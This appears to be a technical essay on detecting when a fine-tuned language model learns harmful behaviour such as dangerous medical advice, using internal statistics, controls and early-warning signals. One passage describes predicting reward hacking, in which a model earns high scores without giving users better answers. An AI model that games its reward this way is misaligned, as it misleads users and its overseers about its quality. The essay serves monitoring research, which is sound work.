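Dividing the threshold by 1,280 is too strict when the comparisons overlap this much. A better control is to train several comparison runs, scale every statistic by its usual variation, and record the largest jump anywhere in each run. If the run of interest were no different from 19 comparison runs, it would have the largest jump of all 20 one time in 20. Recalculating the statistic on a second set of inputs takes much less computation, and it would reveal a jump that came only from the first sample.

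### Ruling out the training setup

A real change in a statistic may still come from how the developer trained or measured the model. For example, a falling learning rate can raise curvature by itself, and a single unusual batch can move the weights further than the batches before and after it do.

The earlier test of the learning-rate schedule, which trained two copies from one checkpoint, is what Barez and colleagues call a forked run. The developer could also fork the medical run at step 550 and change only the order of the remaining batches. If the fall in effective rank moves with one batch, that batch is the likely cause. If the fall stays near step 600 regardless of the order, the cause is more likely the schedule or the accumulated training.

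Changes in the inputs can also cause a jump. In reinforcement learning, it is convenient to compute activations on the model's latest answers, but those answers change during training. If they become repetitive, effective rank may fall because the text is less varied, even if the layer would process any given text as before. Running every checkpoint on the same fixed texts rules out this explanation. Repeating the measurement on a different kind of text would show whether the change is limited to medical questions.

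Researchers can also use forked runs to test whether two models have settled into different solutions. They average the models' weights in varying proportions and calculate the loss for each mixture. If the two models have losses of 1.2 and 1.0, a loss of 1.8 halfway between them indicates a barrier, while a loss of 1.1 does not. Barez and colleagues note that a barrier suggests the models use different mechanisms, but models with no barrier between them may still use different ones. The developer could apply this test to the checkpoints at steps 600 and 650, though a barrier there wouldn't be evidence about medical advice in particular.

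### Matching the change to behaviour

A loose definition makes it easy to find a coincidence in time. Suppose effective rank in layer 20 jumps five times during the run, and the developer accepts any jump within 50 steps of the change in behaviour. If the jumps fall at random, the chance that at least one qualifies is 41 per cent. If the developer also accepts jumps up to 200 steps earlier, as possible precursors, the chance rises to 76 per cent. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing the window, and whether the jump should come before or after the change in behaviour, without looking at the run that will test it.

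It isn't obvious in advance whether a statistic will change before or after a model generalizes. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a widening gap between the two largest singular values of a model's weights. In modular arithmetic, the gap opened before the model generalized. In two language-like tasks, matching brackets and translating commands into actions, it opened afterwards and kept widening for thousands of steps. Studying only arithmetic might therefore have suggested that the gap could be used to predict generalization, which it couldn't in the other two tasks.

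A model's behaviour may also change sharply without any sharp change inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences. No single head changed sharply, but their contributions added up to a sharp change in the model's output. In such a case, the model would have been learning the behaviour long before it appeared at step 600.

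### Hidden progress during a loss plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers from scratch. As well as timing, they studied the effect of changing parts of the model during training. In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers and has to copy the first, then add each neighbouring pair and give the remainder after dividing by 17. For an input that begins 5, 14, 9, the correct output begins 5, 2, 6. The model had one layer with one attention head. It saw new examples at every step, so it couldn't memorize them, and the learning rate was constant.

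The model soon learned to copy the first number, but the loss hardly fell between about steps 50 and 150. Early in this plateau, about 80 per cent of its outputs were the same as the next output. Its hidden states at different output positions were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse.

They also measured the share of attention that went to the inputs needed for each output. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run, and part of the rise happened during the plateau, while the repetition and the collapse were already easing. The loss then dropped suddenly. The internal change therefore began before the drop in loss and was more gradual.

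To test whether attention caused the plateau, they multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start of training. The model learned faster, and the similarity between hidden states peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau longer. They also froze the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run and trained the other parts from scratch, and the plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead froze the feed-forward layer, or only the embeddings and the output layer.

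This is strong evidence that slow learning in the attention layer causes the plateau in these models. It is weaker evidence that the collapse causes the plateau, since the collapse may be a by-product. Gopalani and Hu changed attention and saw the collapse change with it, but they did not change the collapse alone.

The collapse also appeared across tasks, in several kinds of arithmetic and sequence problems and early in the pretraining of larger models. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The measurements in larger models used text that each model had just generated, which in Pythia was often a single token repeated. Repetitive text might explain some of the similarity, although sampling the tokens at random gave similar results.

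CKA and effective rank could miss such a collapse. A cosine of 0.95 between hidden states can mean that they all share one component, which accounts for 95 per cent of their squared length. CKA subtracts the mean, which removes that component and leaves only the differences between the states. The attention measure was more informative, but calculating it required knowing which inputs the correct solution uses, and nobody knows this for dangerous medical advice.

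### Changes that other training would also cause

Fine-tuning on medical questions changes a model's tone, answer length and vocabulary as well as its advice, and any of these changes could lower the effective rank of layer 20. How strongly a fall in rank suggests that the model has learned to give dangerous advice therefore depends on how often the rank also falls in models that haven't. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model has learned this at 50 per cent. If the rank falls in 90 per cent of runs where the model learns this and 80 per cent of runs where it doesn't, seeing a fall raises the chance only to 53 per cent. If the second figure is 5 per cent instead of 80, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

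*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows how a signal can lose its specificity. Howe trained two-layer transformers from scratch on artificial languages and predicted when they would form induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. The signal was the earlier appearance of a head that attends to the previous token. As a control, Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, which gave them no reason to form induction heads, and the signal never appeared in any of them.

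Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for predicting ordinary text. In ten more runs without repetition, the signal appeared every time, although induction heads never formed. The signal still marked a real change in the model, but the change served another purpose. Requiring a small improvement in copying at the same moment removed all ten false alarms.

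The equivalent control for the medical model is a run on harmless data that changes the weights by the same amount. If the two runs changed the weights by different amounts, the developer might only discover that larger updates change effective rank more.

### Testing whether the layer matters

Even a specific and well-timed change in one layer can be a by-product of learning in another. For example, layer 12 may have learned to produce dangerous advice, and layer 20 may have changed only because its inputs did. To test this, the developer can freeze layer 20 during training or restore its original weights afterwards. Freezing a layer may also slow learning overall, as it may have done in the backdoor experiments on critical layers. The developer therefore needs a second run with a different layer frozen, and the models from both runs should learn the ordinary medical material equally well.

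A negative result is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. If restoring layer 20 changes nothing, the layer may be irrelevant, or another layer may have taken over its role. Restoring layers in pairs would help distinguish these cases.

Berti and colleagues suggest a stricter test for claims about mechanisms. A proposed mechanism should screen off the underlying weights, meaning that once researchers know the mechanism's state, the remaining details of the weights add little to their prediction of the behaviour. A statistic like effective rank would almost certainly fail this test, because layers with the same effective rank can behave in completely different ways.

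### Early-warning signals from physics

The methods described so far explain a jump after it has happened. Some researchers hope to detect a transition beforehand, using signals that physicists, ecologists and climate scientists already use. A system in a stable state returns to it after a small disturbance. As a continuous transition approaches, the pull towards that state weakens, so disturbances last longer and accumulate, an effect called critical slowing down.

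Suppose a system loses a fraction $k$ of its distance from the stable state at each step, while fresh noise with variance 1 pushes it away. Then

$$\text{correlation between successive steps} = 1-k, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1-(1-k)^2}$$

As $k$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.99, and the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3 and 50. A first-order transition may come without warning, because noise can push the system into a different stable state while the pull toward its current state is still strong.

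For gradient descent, $k$ is the learning rate times the curvature, so lowering the learning rate also raises the correlation, but it reduces the variance because each step adds less noise. An increase in both correlation and variance at a constant learning rate would therefore be better evidence than an increase in correlation alone.

Hennick and Corlouer proposed a related signal for neural networks in 2026. They record the losses on a set of probe examples over a window of recent steps, compute the covariance matrix of those losses, and use the variance of its eigenvalues as the signal. If four losses fluctuate independently with variance 1, all four eigenvalues are 1 and the signal is 0. If they move in perfect unison, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the signal is 3. The idea is that the losses start to move together once the optimizer finds a change in the weights that helps all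 the examples, perhaps before the model can perform the new task.

But the losses also move together during steady learning. If all four fall by 0.1 at every step, the covariance matrix again has only one nonzero eigenvalue, although nothing sudden is about to happen. The signal could also easily miss a change in medical advice if the probe examples include no medical questions. Howe adds that Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal in four settings but didn't report how much warning it gave or how often it raised false alarms.

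Evidence from other fields is a reason for caution. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for honey bee colony collapse. It cites an earlier study in which early-warning signals falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice.

### How few false alarms would be enough

A monitor that checks every step needs a very low false-alarm rate per check. At 5 per cent, it would raise about 50 false alarms in a 1,000-step run. If the checks were independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm in the run to 5 per cent would require a rate of about 0.005 per cent per check.

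Even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per run may be too high when dangerous transitions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 fine-tuning runs contain one, and the monitor detects 9 of them. The other 990 runs would produce about 50 false alarms, so only 15 per cent of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9 per cent per run. A developer might accept a higher rate if each alarm only meant repeating a cheap test rather than stopping an expensive run.

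Showing that a signal rarely raises false alarms takes many control runs. Howe's combined signal raised none in 33 runs that could not form induction heads, but this is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 8.7 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.9 per cent would take about 330 such runs without an alarm.

Howe's study also shows how to measure whether a signal gives useful warning. Across 30 runs with identical settings and different seeds, the first signal came a median of 975 steps before induction heads appeared, or about 15 per cent of the run. The best threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Without the lead times, the two signals might have seemed equally useful.

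Before training new models, Howe predicted that induction heads would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal. The prediction held in all 10 runs with a different model size and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled this delay. A new rule, that the heads would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the signal, then held in all five runs at an untested learning rate. The ratio might work only because changing the learning rate changes the speed of every part of training by a similar factor.

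Signals that require no knowledge of the mechanism did worse. In grokking experiments, one of Howe's spectral measures seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a test with rules fixed beforehand, it raised false alarms in runs that never generalized and mostly responded to the experimenter's changes to training. All of this comes from a single-author preprint on small models trained from scratch, so the methods are more likely than the numbers to carry over to fine-tuning.

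Some evidence comes from fine-tuning itself. Barez and colleagues describe a predictor of reward hacking, in which a language model learns to earn high scores without giving users better answers. The predictor's inputs include the variety of the language model's outputs and how far the model has moved from its starting point. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the predictor ranks them correctly 82 per cent of the time. However, if its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would detect only about 15 per cent of the cases that led to reward hacking.

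### An experiment that could support the claim

To test the claim about layer 20, the developer should treat the original run as exploratory and write down a prediction for new runs. The prediction might be that the effective rank of layer 20, measured on a fixed set of 1,000 texts, will fall by at least 15 per cent during the 50 steps before the share of answers giving dangerous advice passes 10 per cent. The developer then has one comparison to test instead of 1,280.

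The next stage is to train ten models with different seeds and measure them at every step. Saving all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes per step. Saving one averaged activation vector per text in all 32 layers takes about 0.26 gigabytes if the layers have 4,096 dimensions, and is enough to calculate CKA and effective rank later. The developer also needs a continuous measure of behaviour, such as the probability of a dangerous answer to each of several fixed questions. If either order were equally likely, the probability that effective rank would change before behaviour in all ten runs would be 1 in 1,024.

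Each run needs a matched control, and the right one depends on the claim. For a model fine-tuned on dangerous advice, a good control would be training on correct answers to the same questions. Shuffling the dangerous answers among the questions would work poorly, because the model would still learn from dangerous text. Shuffling would work better if the claim were about a skill such as solving equations, because it keeps the vocabulary and format but removes the connection between question and answer that the model has to learn.

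To equalize the weight change, the developer can compare checkpoints at the same distance from the original model instead of at the same step. If the control takes 900 steps to move as far as the main run moves in 600, the developer would compare the control at step 900 with the main run at step 600. The learning rate should be constant so that it doesn't differ between the two checkpoints. The developer should also check that layer 20 itself has moved equally far in both runs, because individual layers can move by very different amounts even when the total distance is the same.

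In another set of runs, the developer would freeze layer 20 shortly before the expected fall, and in a further set, layer 12. If dangerous advice drops from 40 to 5 per cent of answers with layer 20 frozen but only to 35 per cent with layer 12 frozen, while ordinary medical accuracy is the same in both, then layer 20 probably helps cause the behaviour. With ten seeds for each condition, this would take 40 runs, which is realistic for a small model but not for a very large one. Howe notes that developers of the most advanced models typically have only a single run.

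### What geometry leaves out

Even this experiment would not show what layer 20 had learned unless the developer already had dangerous advice in mind. Effective rank does not depend on which directions a layer uses, so doubling the strength of a direction for flattery could change it by the same amount as doubling one for formality. Curvature and CKA scores also reduce a large change to a single number. The Gram matrices used to compute CKA contain more information, such as which inputs have moved closer together, but this is lost in the score.

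Behavioural tests show most directly what a model has learned, because they show how it answers questions, but they cover only the questions a researcher thinks of. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a text is dangerous, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe did better than chance at recognizing positive reviews even in a random network, presumably because different words still produced different activations. A random network is therefore a useful baseline for any probe.

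For some traits, researchers can also measure movement along a direction whose meaning they established beforehand. Barez and colleagues describe such directions, called persona vectors, for traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the corresponding vector. A developer could track this movement at every checkpoint, but only for traits chosen in advance.

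Comparing internal features requires less guesswork. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary of features for the original and fine-tuned models, so researchers can look for features that only one model uses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes, and introduces one designed to detect them. Barez and colleagues warn that features can drift during training, so researchers may mistake an old feature that has moved for a new one.

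Even a simpler method reveals a lot about what a model learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that included false facts, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each original and fine-tuned model, then averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations over the first few tokens. They converted this average into words and also added it to the model's activations while the model wrote.

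One of the models had trained only on sequences of numbers, but this gave it a preference for cats. Its average difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats. The researchers then gave such results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. Another language model graded the answers against the true purpose. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

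CKA can't detect this signal because it ignores any shift shared by all the inputs. The mean-shift measure in the layer-wise study of SFT would detect it but record only the shift's length, while the content is in its direction.

When the researchers removed the shift, the model performed worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. They suspect the shift is a form of overfitting to data that all share one theme. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the training set removed most of the shift, so the method may reveal much less about broader fine-tuning.

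The published comparison uses finished models, but the same calculation would work at every checkpoint. For the medical model, the developer could measure how far each checkpoint had moved along the final shift. If that distance grew steadily from the first step, there would be little reason to say the model learned the material at step 600, even if it gave its first dangerous answer then.
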